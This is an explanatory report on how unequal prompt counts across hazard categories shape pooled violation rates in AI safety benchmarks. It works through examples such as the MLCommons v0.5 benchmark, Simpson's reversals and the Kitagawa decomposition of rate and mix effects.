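# How unequal prompt counts weight hazards in AI safety benchmarks

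## How a pooled violation rate weights each hazard

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for judging the responses. Its builders decide which kinds of harm to cover, such as hate speech, weapons or self-harm, and assign each prompt to one of these hazard categories. A tester sends the prompts to a model, and people or another model judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's safety rules. The model's violation rate is the share of responses that break them, so lower is better. Some benchmarks instead publish the share of responses that pass, but the arithmetic below is the same.

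People who compare models usually want one figure for the whole benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that existing safety benchmarks mostly rank models on simple frequencies, often aggregated across very different categories of risk. These categories rarely have the same number of prompts, and one with 1,000 prompts counts ten times as much in the total as one with 100, whether or not anyone intended it.

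One of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, is HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The leaderboard averages the judgements on all HarmBench prompts into one score, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Of the 398 prompts they analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 67 concern cybercrime and 25 concern harassment. Copyright therefore has a quarter of the weight in the HarmBench score, four times as much as harassment. Giving copyright the most weight is odd if, as Stewart and colleagues argue, whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training and much less on any disposition to decline harmful requests.

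### Two averages and an identity

Suppose a benchmark has K hazard categories and N prompts in total. Category k contains nₖ prompts, and the model gives one response to each. If vₖ of these responses break the rules, the category's violation rate is rₖ = vₖ/nₖ.

Two common methods combine the K category rates into a single number. The pooled rate is the number of violating responses divided by the total number of responses across all categories. The equal-weight average is the sum of the category rates rₖ divided by K. Machine-learning researchers call the first a micro-average and the second a macro-average. The survey *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) describes the micro-average as a per-document average and the macro-average as a per-category average. The same description applies to safety testing, with prompts in place of documents.

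The pooled rate looks as if it had no category weights in it at all, since the categories never appear in its definition. They are there all the same. The total number of violating responses is the sum of the vₖ, and each vₖ equals nₖ × rₖ. Dividing by N gives

pooled rate = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × rₖ

The pooled violation rate is a weighted average of the category rates, where each category's weight is its share of the prompts, nₖ/N. This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any judge. The equal-weight average instead gives each of the K categories a weight of 1/K.

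If a model's violation rate in category k rises by one percentage point, the pooled rate rises by nₖ/N of a point. The ratio of two categories' prompt counts therefore determines how much a change in one offsets a change in the other. If one category has ten times as many prompts as another, a developer can let the violation rate in the smaller category rise by ten points, lower the rate in the larger one by one point, and leave the pooled rate unchanged.

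An example from outside safety shows how the two averages can differ. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, describes a classifier that sorts 100 observations into three classes and gets 80 right. Its pooled recall (the share of true cases it finds) is 80.0%. Its equal-weight average recall is 74.4%, because it finds only half the cases in one class, and that class counts for a third of the average.

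The identity is this tidy only because the denominator of a violation rate is a count of prompts, which the model under test cannot affect. Some safety papers average a different quantity. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports macro and micro scores side by side over 15 categories of unsafe content, for filters that have to recognise the category, and the quantity it averages is F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A pooled F1 is also a weighted average of the category F1 scores, but each weight is proportional to twice the correct detections plus the false alarms plus the misses. The filter's own behaviour enters the weights, so two filters tested on identical data can have different ones. With violation rates, all models that answer the same prompts share the same weights. (If they answer different prompts the shares may differ too, and then even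 a Simpson's reversal is possible, in which one model is better in every category and yet worse in the pooled rate.)

Anyone combining whole benchmarks faces the same choice. *RePolicy* (2026), on safeguards for AI agents, covers six benchmarks of between 289 and 2,653 examples. Its headline score gives each benchmark one sixth of the weight, regardless of size. The evaluation code also records a pooled score as a diagnostic, which the paper gives a separate name. HELM Safety pools prompts within HarmBench, then takes a mean over its component benchmarks. A single published score can therefore reflect prompt shares at one level and other weights at the next.

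### A worked case: the MLCommons benchmark of 2024

A full calculation requires the prompt count and violation rate for each hazard category. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, published both in April 2024 for a trial version of its safety benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested 13 anonymised models on 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. They warned that nobody should use this version to assess real systems, so this report uses it only as a historical example to show the arithmetic.

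Hate has 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, or 63.2%, while suicide and self-harm has 1,810, or 4.2%. This imbalance comes from the way the prompts were written, not from a judgment by the working group that hate is fifteen times as important as suicide. Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments by hand, each naming a harmful activity or viewpoint, and a program combined these with 32 templates that turn a fragment into a question, a statement of intent, a request for approval and so on. The fragments were spread almost evenly across the categories, with between 90 and 120 in each. Hate had 100 of the 725, or 13.8%.

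The imbalance arose afterwards, when the program inserted the names of protected groups into the hate fragments, producing a separate prompt for each group. It did the same to a lesser extent for violent crimes, using the names of terrorist groups and actors. Child sexual exploitation started with exactly as many fragments as hate, 75 activities and 25 viewpoints, and ended with 2,050 prompts. Hate ended with 25,200 more, all from the inserted names. A model may treat insults against one group differently from insults against another, which is a decent reason to have many hate prompts but has no bearing on how much hate should count relative to weapons or suicide.

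One can see how the shares affect a score by applying them to the category rates that Vidgen and colleagues report for their reference model, the baseline for grading the other models. The last two columns of the table show how much each category contributes to each total.

| Hazard category | Prompts | Prompt share | Violation rate | Part of the pooled rate | Part of the equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
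| Hate | 27,250 | 63.2% | 1.3% | 71% | 17% |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 11.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 7% |
| Non-violent crimes | 2,530 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 4% | 9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2,290 | 5.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 4% | 12% |
| Sex-related crimes | 2,050 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 12% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1,810 | 4.2% | 0.9% | 3% | 12% |
| Total | 43,090 | 100% | | 1.16% | 1.09% |

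In the row for hate, the prompt share times the rate is 0.632 × 1.3%, or 0.82 of a percentage point. For sex-related crimes, it is 0.048 × 3.0%, or 0.14 of a point. The seven products add up to a pooled rate of about 1.16%. The equal-weight average is the sum of the seven rates, 7.6%, divided by seven, or about 1.09%.

The two totals are nearly equal, but individual hazards contribute very different shares to each. Hate supplies about 71% of the pooled rate and 17% of the equal-weight average. Sex-related crimes, where the reference model did worst by a wide margin, supply 12% of the pooled rate and 39% of the equal-weight average. If the rate for sex-related crimes doubled to 6.0%, the pooled rate would rise only from 1.16% to 1.30%, while the equal-weight average would rise from 1.09% to 1.51%. Doubling the hate rate would raise the pooled rate to 1.98% and the equal-weight average to only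 1.27%. By the exchange rate described above, one percentage point on hate changes the pooled rate as much as about 13 points on sex-related crimes.

The totals agree here more or less by luck. Write r̄ for the equal-weight average. The gap between the two totals is then

pooled rate − r̄ = Σₖ (nₖ/N − 1/K) × (rₖ − r̄)

A category widens or narrows the gap only if its share of prompts differs from 1/K and its rate differs from the average. Hate has far more than a seventh of the prompts, but its rate of 1.3% is near the average, so it adds only 0.10 of a point. Sex-related crimes have a rate far above the average but less than a seventh of the prompts, so they subtract 0.18. The other five categories each have less than a seventh of the prompts and a below-average rate, and together they add 0.15, leaving a gap of 0.08 of a point. If the model had done as badly on hate as on sex-related crimes,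 with the other rates unchanged, the pooled rate would have been about 2.2% and the equal-weight average 1.3%.

Vidgen and colleagues print an "Overall" figure of 1.2% beneath the seven rates but don't state how they computed it. Since the rates are rounded to one decimal, the true pooled rate could be anywhere from 1.11% to 1.21%, which is consistent with that figure. The true equal-weight average could be anywhere from 1.04% to 1.14%, which is too low to round to 1.2%. This suggests that "Overall" is the pooled rate but doesn't establish it, because the working group used the worst of three candidate models as the reference for each category. The seven rates may therefore come from different models, and "Overall" may describe something slightly different from their pooled rate.

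Prompt shares did not decide the official result either. The working group turned each category's violation rate into a grade, mostly by comparison with the reference model, and then gave every model the lowest of its seven category grades. A category with 1,810 prompts can therefore lower a model's overall grade as much as one with 27,250. Prompt shares do affect a pooled rate in the same paper. Across all 13 models, an automated judge called LlamaGuard marked 27,045 of 560,170 responses (4.8%) as unsafe, and 63.2% of the 560,170 responses answer hate prompts.

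The paper's check of this judge provides a second example of the identity. Human annotators reviewed 660 responses that LlamaGuard had marked unsafe and 660 that it had marked safe. They agreed with it on 54.2% of the former and 86.7% of the latter. Weighting the two groups equally gives an accuracy of 70.4%. In the full set, though, only 4.8% of responses were marked unsafe, and weighting the same two rates by those shares gives an accuracy of about 85% (Vidgen and colleagues print 85.6%, but their figures give 85.1%). Annotators also rejected nearly half of the unsafe verdicts they reviewed, so every rₖ in the table measures how often a judge known to raise false alarms marked responses unsafe.

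The templates would still affect the results if every category had equal weight, because the identity also applies within a category. The MLCommons prompts imitate different users, including a typical adult and a malicious one. The malicious user accounts for 97% of the hate prompts and 65% of those on child sexual exploitation, again because of the inserted group names. Vidgen and colleagues found that many models respond unsafely more often to malicious users than to typical ones. The hate rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts within that category.

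### Where unequal counts come from

Templates are an unusually visible cause of unequal counts. In other benchmarks, one reason counts differ is that some prompts are easier to write. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with add-on instructions and scripts, states that its test cases are deliberately unbalanced across attack methods. Its construction prioritizes runnable cases and coverage of 30 risk categories over equal numbers, and the count for each method reflects how naturally that method produces the risk in question. These counts are for attack methods, not hazards, but the same mechanism applies to hazards, because a builder who needs one more working prompt will write it for a hazard where prompts come easily.

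Merging older datasets is probably the most common cause of unequal prompt counts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), for example, combines 200 requests from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, all published sets of harmful requests. None of the three covered privacy or suicide and self-harm, so Wang and colleagues wrote 30 prompts on those topics. They then removed near-duplicates and a handful of items on child sexual abuse, which left 875 prompts.

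The 30 handwritten prompts are 3.4% of that pool. Wang and colleagues sort the pool into nine hazard categories, so equal weights would give the two missing categories 22% between them. The share is low because three earlier teams left suicide out and a fourth wrote just enough prompts to cover it, and it doesn't measure how grave the subject is. Wang and colleagues use the pool as raw material for harder test items and compute no pooled violation rate on it, so the shares do no harm in their own work. They would matter if someone else reported the percentage of the 875 requests that a model answers.

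Removing duplicates from the pool also changed how much each benchmark counted. Removing them is sensible, since a request that appears five times in slightly different words would otherwise count five times, but some benchmarks contain more duplicates than others. A program compared the requests by meaning and dropped 183 that were too similar to another. Together with the separate exclusion of five items, this cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 360 and StrongREJECT from 313 to 285, and left HarmBench at 200. AdvBench's share of the pool fell from 49% to 41%, while HarmBench's rose from 19% to 23% with no new prompts. A different similarity threshold would have produced different shares, and people set such thresholds to reduce redundancy, with little thought to the relative importance of fraud and harassment.

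Unequal prompt counts carry over when researchers reuse datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners of red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Ten had reused existing datasets, some because little else was available when they started and others because earlier papers had used the same data and a fair comparison seemed to require it. The paper found that reuse passed on redundancy and imbalance across risk categories, and that practitioners seldom questioned the definitions of harm that came with the data. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), whose builders did examine earlier data, reports marked imbalances in ten earlier datasets.

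Prompt counts sometimes do express a judgement. One practitioner in the interviews had filled most of his dataset with illegal activities because he thought them "most important and most straightforward", and he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. His ranking of harms is defensible, but he had two motives, importance and ease, and readers cannot tell from the count how much each contributed. A reader who later sees a pooled rate on such data cannot distinguish this case from that of the group names in the MLCommons templates.

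Another practitioner removed all 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels did not match his understanding of a copyright violation. Based on the counts Stewart and colleagues give, removing them also raises every other category's weight in the pooled rate by a third. Cybercrime's weight, for example, rises from 17% to 22%.

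## When pooled and per-category comparisons disagree

If the practitioner who removed the copyright prompts from HarmBench tests two models on the rest, the same new weights apply to both. The pooled rate may then put the models in an order that other weights would reverse, but it can never rank a model behind a rival that does worse in every category. That would be a Simpson's reversal, which can occur only when the two models have different shares of prompts across categories. A weight-dependent ranking and a Simpson's reversal have different causes and call for different remedies, although people sometimes use "Simpson's paradox" for any conflict between a total and its parts.

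### Why shared prompts rule out a reversal

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts and a judge scores every answer. If A has the lower violation rate in every category, it also has fewer violating responses in each one, since both models faced the same number of prompts there. A therefore has fewer violating responses in total, and because both totals are divided by the same N, A also has the lower pooled rate.

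The identity for the pooled rate also shows how large A's lead can be. Write wₖ for the prompt share of category k, and aₖ and bₖ for the two models' violation rates in it. Then

A's pooled rate − B's pooled rate = Σₖ wₖ × (aₖ − bₖ)

The gap in the pooled rate is a weighted average of the gaps within categories, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If A's lead ranges from two to six points across categories, its pooled lead is also between two and six points, whatever the prompt counts. This holds for any positive weights, as long as they are the same for both models, so an equal-weight average cannot reverse the comparison either. Under dominance, where A is at least as good in every category and better in at least one, A still has the better overall rate.

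Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox* that, with two options and two groups, a reversal can occur only if the options have different numbers of trials in at least one group. Different numbers are not enough, though. If a tester samples five answers per prompt from one model and one from the other, the counts differ in every category but the shares are identical, and the formula above still applies. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also prove that each option's success rate must differ between the groups, so with two hazards, a model that fails equally often on both cannot be part of a reversal.

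The proof requires a denominator that the models cannot change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* that accuracy has such a denominator but precision, the share of a filter's alarms that are correct, does not. Pooling can therefore reverse the ranking of two filters by precision even when both are tested on the same data. Suppose filter X raises 10 alarms on hate, 9 of them correct, and 90 on weapons, 45 of them correct. On the same data, filter Y raises 90 alarms on hate, 72 of them correct, and 10 on weapons, 4 of them correct. X is more precise on both hate (90% to 80%) and weapons (50% to 40%), but its pooled precision is 54% and Y's is 76%.

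### A ranking that depends on the weights

Shared prompts leave plenty of room for disagreement when each model is better at something. Take a benchmark with 900 hate prompts and 100 weapons prompts, and two models with these results:

| | Hate (900 prompts) | Weapons (100 prompts) | Pooled rate | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% (18 violations) | 20% (20 violations) | 3.8% | 11.0% |
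| Model B | 5% (45 violations) | 2% (2 violations) | 4.7% | 3.5% |

A leads on the pooled rate and B leads on the equal-weight average, and both figures are correct. A is three points better on hate and B is 18 points better on weapons, so the ranking depends on how much weight each hazard gets.

Let w be the weight of hate and 1 − w the weight of weapons. A's lead on hate is then worth 3w points, and B's lead on weapons is worth 18(1 − w). These are equal when w is 6/7, or about 85.7%, so A wins overall only if hate has more weight than that. The pooled rate gives hate a weight of 90%, just above this threshold.

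The threshold can also be stated as a number of prompts. With 100 weapons prompts, the models tie at 600 hate prompts, with 32 violations each. If the builders had stopped at 500 hate prompts, B would have led the pooled ranking with 27 violations to A's 30. A program like the one that inserted group names into the MLCommons prompts could take a benchmark from 500 hate prompts to 900 in an afternoon, which would move the lead from B to A without any change to either model.

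Changing the weights can reverse the order of any two models if each is better in at least one category, because nearly all the weight can go to a category that either model wins. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which deals with general ability rather than safety, found that 29.5% of model pairs change order between science questions and questions on art and sports. It also measures how differently two models perform by averaging the absolute gaps between them across categories. For models A and B, that average is 10.5 points, while their pooled rates differ by 0.9 points.

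The 0.9-point gap may also be noise. Percus and Percus (2018), in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*, give a large-sample formula for the probability that one underlying rate exceeds another. Applied to the table, with the two sets of responses treated as independent samples, the formula gives a probability of about 84% that A's true pooled rate is lower than B's. The probabilities that A is truly better on hate and that B is truly better on weapons are each above 99.9%. These are the two differences that matter, and they nearly cancel in the pooled rate.

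None of this is Simpson's paradox. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list the 27 ways in which one option can be better than, equal to or worse than another in two groups and in the total, and they count only four as Simpson's paradox. In those four, one option is better in both groups but not in the total. A and B don't fit this pattern because each is better in a different group.

### A true reversal

A developer tests an old release of a model on 100 hate prompts and 900 weapons prompts. Later it tests a new release on 900 hate prompts and 100 weapons prompts.

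| | Hate | Weapons | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 12 of 100 (12%) | 27 of 900 (3%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |
| New release | 90 of 900 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

The new release is better on both hazards, yet its pooled failure rate is more than twice as high. Both releases fail far more often on hate than on weapons, and the second test consists mostly of hate prompts. The equal-weight average, which uses the same weights for both releases, falls from 7.5% to 6.0%.

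A smaller change in prompt shares can also distort the comparison. If hate made up a share h of the second test, the new release would have a pooled rate of 2% + 8% × h. This equals the old rate of 3.9% when h is 23.75%, so raising the share of hate from 10% to about 24% is enough to hide the improvement completely. At 15%, the pooled rate falls to 3.2%, but this drop of 0.7 points is smaller than the improvement on either hazard. If both tests used the same shares, the pooled change would lie between the changes for the two hazards, so a pooled change outside that range is a sign that the shares have changed.

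Analysts call this influence of group sizes on a total a mix effect. Armstrong and Wattenberg (2014), in *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox*, consider mix effects without a reversal more dangerous in some ways than those with one, because readers see no contradiction that would alert them. In their example of a full reversal, the median weekly wage in the United States rose by 0.9% after inflation between 2000 and 2013, although it fell in all four education groups, by between 1.2% and 7.9%. Over the same period, the number of employed people with at least a bachelor's degree grew from 27.8 million to 37.0 million, while the number with no degree shrank. When the *New York Times* published these figures, some readers assumed the journalist had made an error.

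Armstrong and Wattenberg attribute part of the confusion to ordinary charts. A bar chart of category rates leaves out the weights, but a reader needs the rates and weights from both before and after to see what changed. They propose a "comet chart", which draws each group as a streak from its old size and rate to its new ones.

### Splitting the change into a rate effect and a mix effect

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that can split the 5.3-point rise into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the test. Demographers use it, for instance, to compare the death rates of two countries whose populations differ in age.

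It helps to begin with two pooled rates that nobody observed. On the new mix of prompts, the old release would have scored 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 3%, or 11.1%. On the old mix, the new release would have scored 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. (This assumes that a release's rate within a category stays the same when the number of prompts changes.) There are now two routes from 3.9% to 9.2%:

- Change the test first and the model afterwards. The rate goes from 3.9% to 11.1% and then to 9.2%, so the test adds 7.2 points and the model removes 1.9.
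- Change the model first and the test afterwards. The rate goes from 3.9% to 2.8% and then to 9.2%, so the model removes 1.1 points and the test adds 6.4.

The routes disagree because the size of the improvement depends on the test used to measure it. The better release gains more on a test full of hate prompts, where it improved by two points, than on a test full of weapons prompts, where it improved by one. There is no obvious reason to prefer either route, and Kitagawa's method in effect averages the two, giving a rate effect of −1.5 points and a mix effect of +6.8.

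The usual formulas give the same result directly. Let sₖ and rₖ be category k's prompt share and violation rate in the old test, and let s′ₖ and r′ₖ be the corresponding values in the new test.

rate effect = Σₖ ½(sₖ + s′ₖ) × (r′ₖ − rₖ)

mix effect = Σₖ ½(rₖ + r′ₖ) × (s′ₖ − sₖ)

For the rate effect, each hazard's average share over the two tests is 50%. The violation rate fell by two points on hate and one point on weapons, so the rate effect is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5. For the mix effect, the average violation rate is 11% on hate and 2.5% on weapons. Hate's share rose by 80 percentage points and weapons' share fell by 80, so the mix effect is 0.8 × 11 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 8.8 − 2.0 = 6.8. Multiplying out the two formulas and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves only the difference between the pooled rates.

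The hate term, 8.8, and the weapons term, −2.0, have a clear meaning only when added together to give the mix effect. Prompt shares always add up to 100%, so subtracting the same constant from both average rates changes the two terms but not their total. If the rates are measured from their midpoint, 6.75%, hate and weapons contribute +3.4 points each. With two hazards, it is clearer to calculate the mix effect by multiplying the gap between their average rates, 8.5 points, by the shift in share, 0.8. A reversal becomes likely when hazards differ a lot in difficulty, the mix changes a lot, and the model has changed only slightly.

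The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors. A safety team could use it to separate the effect of the hazard mix from that of the mix of simulated users, which also influenced the hate rate in the MLCommons test. The manual also explains why decomposition differs from regression. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor but account for little of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition hardly changed. Similarly, the hazard category may strongly predict violations but produce no mix effect between two models that answered the same prompts.

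### A real case: circulatory disease in Australia

In 2004–05, two national surveys in Australia recorded how many people had long-term diseases of the heart and circulation. The rate was higher among Indigenous Australians than in the general population in every age group from 25 up.

| Age | Indigenous Australians | General population |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
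| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |
| All ages | 12% | 18% |

The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Survey* (2007) gives the Indigenous rate of circulatory disease as 12%, while the rate for the whole population was 18%. Circulatory disease becomes much more common with age, and the Indigenous population was much younger. Age plays the same role here as the hazard category does in the example of the two releases.

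Statisticians usually deal with this by direct standardisation, which gives both populations the same age weights. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Selected chronic conditions among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples* (2007), Indigenous people were 1.5 times as likely as non-Indigenous people to have at least one of three chronic conditions after age adjustment.

The 12% is still correct, and for some purposes it is the right figure to use. A health service that wants to know how many Indigenous patients to expect needs the rate in the population as it is. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue that even for the same data in the same context, either the groups or the total can give the right answer, depending on the question. Comparing category rates shows whether a developer has made its model safer, because it removes the effect of the changed mix. But the mix of requests should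 be included when measuring how often users received a harmful response last month.

### How prompt shares come to differ in safety testing

Few testers would swap the sizes of two categories between releases, but a new version of the benchmark can change the hazard shares in more ordinary ways. For example, a maintainer might remove near-duplicate prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with their pool. If a developer then compares its model's score on the new version with an older model's published score, the two scores may weight the hazards differently.

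Missing responses can have this effect even when every model receives the same prompts. Suppose the developer sends 500 hate prompts and 500 weapons prompts to both of its releases. The old release answers them all, with 60 violations on hate and 15 on weapons, a pooled rate of 7.5%. A filter blocks 400 of the weapons prompts before they reach the new release, and the tester drops these from the results. The new release has 50 violations on hate and 2 on the remaining 100 weapons prompts, a pooled rate of 8.7% (52 of 600). It is better on both hazards but looks worse overall, because the dropped prompts came from the hazard on which it rarely fails. If the tester had counted the blocked prompts as safe responses, its pooled rate would have been 5.2%.

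Dropping responses can also change the category rates themselves, which reweighting cannot fix, because the prompts that reach the model may be easier or harder than those a filter stops. Testers sometimes have good reason to discard outputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which an automated judge flagged responses with no real content as harmful, and the researchers filtered them out. Such filtering changes the hazards' shares of the total if those outputs are more common in some hazards than in others.

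Human testers who choose their own targets add another source of drift. Because they are looking for failures, they have an incentive to focus where a model seems weak. If a new release resists questions about weapons, they may move on to hate, and the pooled rate then reflects their choice of targets as well as the model's behavior. In live traffic, users set the mix, which can change with the news, the season or the arrival of a new group of customers. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* derives a split much like Kitagawa's for rates that change continuously, which would suit a violation rate that a company tracks weekly.

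People can also exploit mix effects. Percus and Percus describe how the maker of Xinlay, a drug that had failed to beat a placebo in either of two trials with different protocols, asked a regulator to let it pool the results. The drug beat the placebo in the pooled data, but the regulator's panel recognised the paradox and refused.

Percus and Percus also show that when a pooled comparison favours one option, the data can always be split into two groups that both favour the other, although the result may not be statistically significant. This is a reason to distrust hazard categories drawn up after seeing the results. But if both models answered the same prompts, no re-sorting can make the model with the worse pooled rate better in every category. The reversal requires putting different fractions of the two options' trials into each group, and moving a shared prompt to another category moves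 both models' answers.

### No documented case in AI safety

No published AI safety result seems to be a clear example of a Simpson's reversal. The nearest claim comes from research on bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small open models to avoid gender bias and tested them before and after on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions on each topic are ambiguous, meaning that the text lacks the information needed to choose and the right answer is some form of "unknown". The other half include that information. Across both kinds of question, the models became more accurate on most topics, but on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, all three became significantly less accurate.

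Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but the label does not seem to fit. In a true reversal, accuracy on a topic would have fallen on both kinds of question but risen overall. The proof above rules that out if every answer counts, because each kind then has a weight of one half both before and after the training. Where a topic improved overall but its ambiguous questions got worse, the other questions must have improved by more. Whether the training helped then depends on the weights, and someone who worries mainly about what a model assumes when it lacks information could reasonably call it harmful. However, the models' response rates also improved, so if the accuracy figures left out unusable answers, the two weights may have changed between the tests.

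The lack of examples is weak evidence that reversals are rare, because readers can't detect a reversal from pooled figures alone. They need each model's prompt counts and violation rates by category.

### What a valid comparison requires

A fair comparison requires more than the same prompt shares. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a difference in attack success rates to support the claim that one system is safer than another. An attack success rate is a violation rate under deliberate pressure, the share of harmful goals for which an attacker gets the model to comply.

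The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities that the two measured rates estimate. To define such a quantity, a tester has to state what counts as a success, the conditions of the attack, and how the harmful goals are distributed. The share of goals in each hazard category is part of that distribution. The old release's 3.9% estimates how often it fails on requests that are mostly about weapons, and the new release's 9.2% estimates how often it fails on requests that are mostly about hate. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't make them more comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such errors to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

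Their main example concerns the number of attempts. A study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same model. For the method with the higher rate, the researchers generated 392 responses per goal, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and had a judge assess it. For the other, they generated one response per goal. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Giving both methods the same prompts does not correct for this difference in attempts.

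The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. Unsuitable prompts can make a rate inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten in each of 16 categories. They found that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven others were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. Because the categories are the same size, the pooled rate and the equal-weight average are identical on this set. Both give a sixteenth of the weight to the political activities category, even though it mostly fails to measure what it is named for.

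Judging errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a judge catches a share t of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable responses. If the true violation rate is α, the measured rate will on average be t × α + f × (1 − α). In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. But t and f are 90% and 30% for one system and 76% and 16% for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also cites a real case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one and rarely made that error with other models.

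Such errors limit the no-reversal proof because it applies to measured rates. If a judge is harsher on one model than on another, the model with the lower measured rate in every category may still be less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. They add that problems of coherence and validity often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the testers logged detailed data. A difference in prompt shares is easier to correct, because anyone who has the prompt counts and violation rates by category can calculate the mix effect or give both models the same weights.

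## The case for pooling prompts as they come

Testing two models on the same prompts rules out a Simpson's reversal, but someone still has to choose how to weight the hazards. The simplest choice is to leave each hazard weighted by its share of the prompts. MLCommons moved to this method after its trial version, which used a model's lowest category grade as its overall grade. In version 1.0, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes, the top-level grade depends on the percentage of all responses that are unsafe, whatever their hazard. *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) states the weights explicitly. It sorts about 15,000 prompts into 32 categories and defines the overall safety score as the average of the category scores, each weighted by its category's share of the prompts. Since these scores count safe responses, the overall score is 100% minus the pooled violation rate.

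### What a pooled rate does well

A pooled rate needs only two counts, so anyone with the judged responses can check it. AILuminate uses the same formula for the overall score and for each hazard, which means the violations listed by hazard must add up to the overall total.

The pooled rate also doesn't depend on the category labels. Tedeschi and colleagues labelled about 10,000 of their prompts with keyword lists and an automatic classifier, and 94 of the 100 labels they checked were right. If that sample is typical, about 600 prompts are in the wrong category. Correcting them would change many category scores and the equal-weight average, but not the pooled rate. Redrawing the categories can also change the equal-weight average but not the pooled rate. ALERT divides its six broad groups into 32 categories, eight of them for hate, so hate has 25% of the weight in an equal-weight average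 over the categories and 17% in one over the groups.

Pooling also usually keeps sampling error low, because every response counts equally. In an ALERT category of 100 prompts, one misjudged response moves the equal-weight average by about 0.03 percentage points and the pooled rate by less than 0.01. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) found some degree of harm in 141 of 1,250 responses, or 11.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.6% to 13.2%. For sexual content alone, 47 of 189 harmful prompts drew a harmful response, with a wider interval of 19.3% to 31.5%. But the pooled rate's narrow interval applies only to that particular mix of prompts.

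Pooling also lets a benchmark's builders publish a total without first agreeing on whether hate speech is worse than instructions for a burglary. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for add-ons to AI agents, pools security checks within three groups and gives the groups equal weight. Because its score uses pass rates and ignores severity, the paper advises readers to treat the score as a summary of how consistently an add-on passes the checks. A pooled violation rate can be read the same way, as a measure of how consistently a model keeps to the rules on the benchmark's prompts.

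Pooling still requires some judgement about harms, because somebody has to decide which categories to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that cannabis is legal in some countries and that users of ALERT can drop the category. Their percentages are consistent with 251 cannabis prompts, less than 2% of the set, of which GPT-4 answered 45 unsafely. Those 45 answers are more than a third of all its violations, and without the category its pooled violation rate would fall from 0.8% to about 0.5%.

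ALERT's ranking of two other models, Zephyr and Mistral, depends on a similar judgement. Zephyr has the higher overall safety score (77.9% to 75.5%) but is less safe on hate and sexual content. Someone who cared mainly about those hazards would put Mistral first, so the published order rests on a weighting of harms that nobody argued for.

### Pooling as an estimate of real use

There is one situation in which prompt shares are exactly the right weights. Suppose a company draws N requests at random from everything its users send. Let qₖ be the share of all requests that belong to category k, with harmless requests as one of the categories, and let pₖ be the probability that a request in that category receives a violating response. Then

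probability that a random request receives a violating response = Σₖ qₖ × pₖ

In a random sample, nₖ/N estimates qₖ and vₖ/nₖ estimates pₖ, so the pooled rate estimates this sum. An equal-weight average would not, unless the categories were equally common or equally risky. The company doesn't need to sort the requests into categories, since the pooled rate is the same either way.

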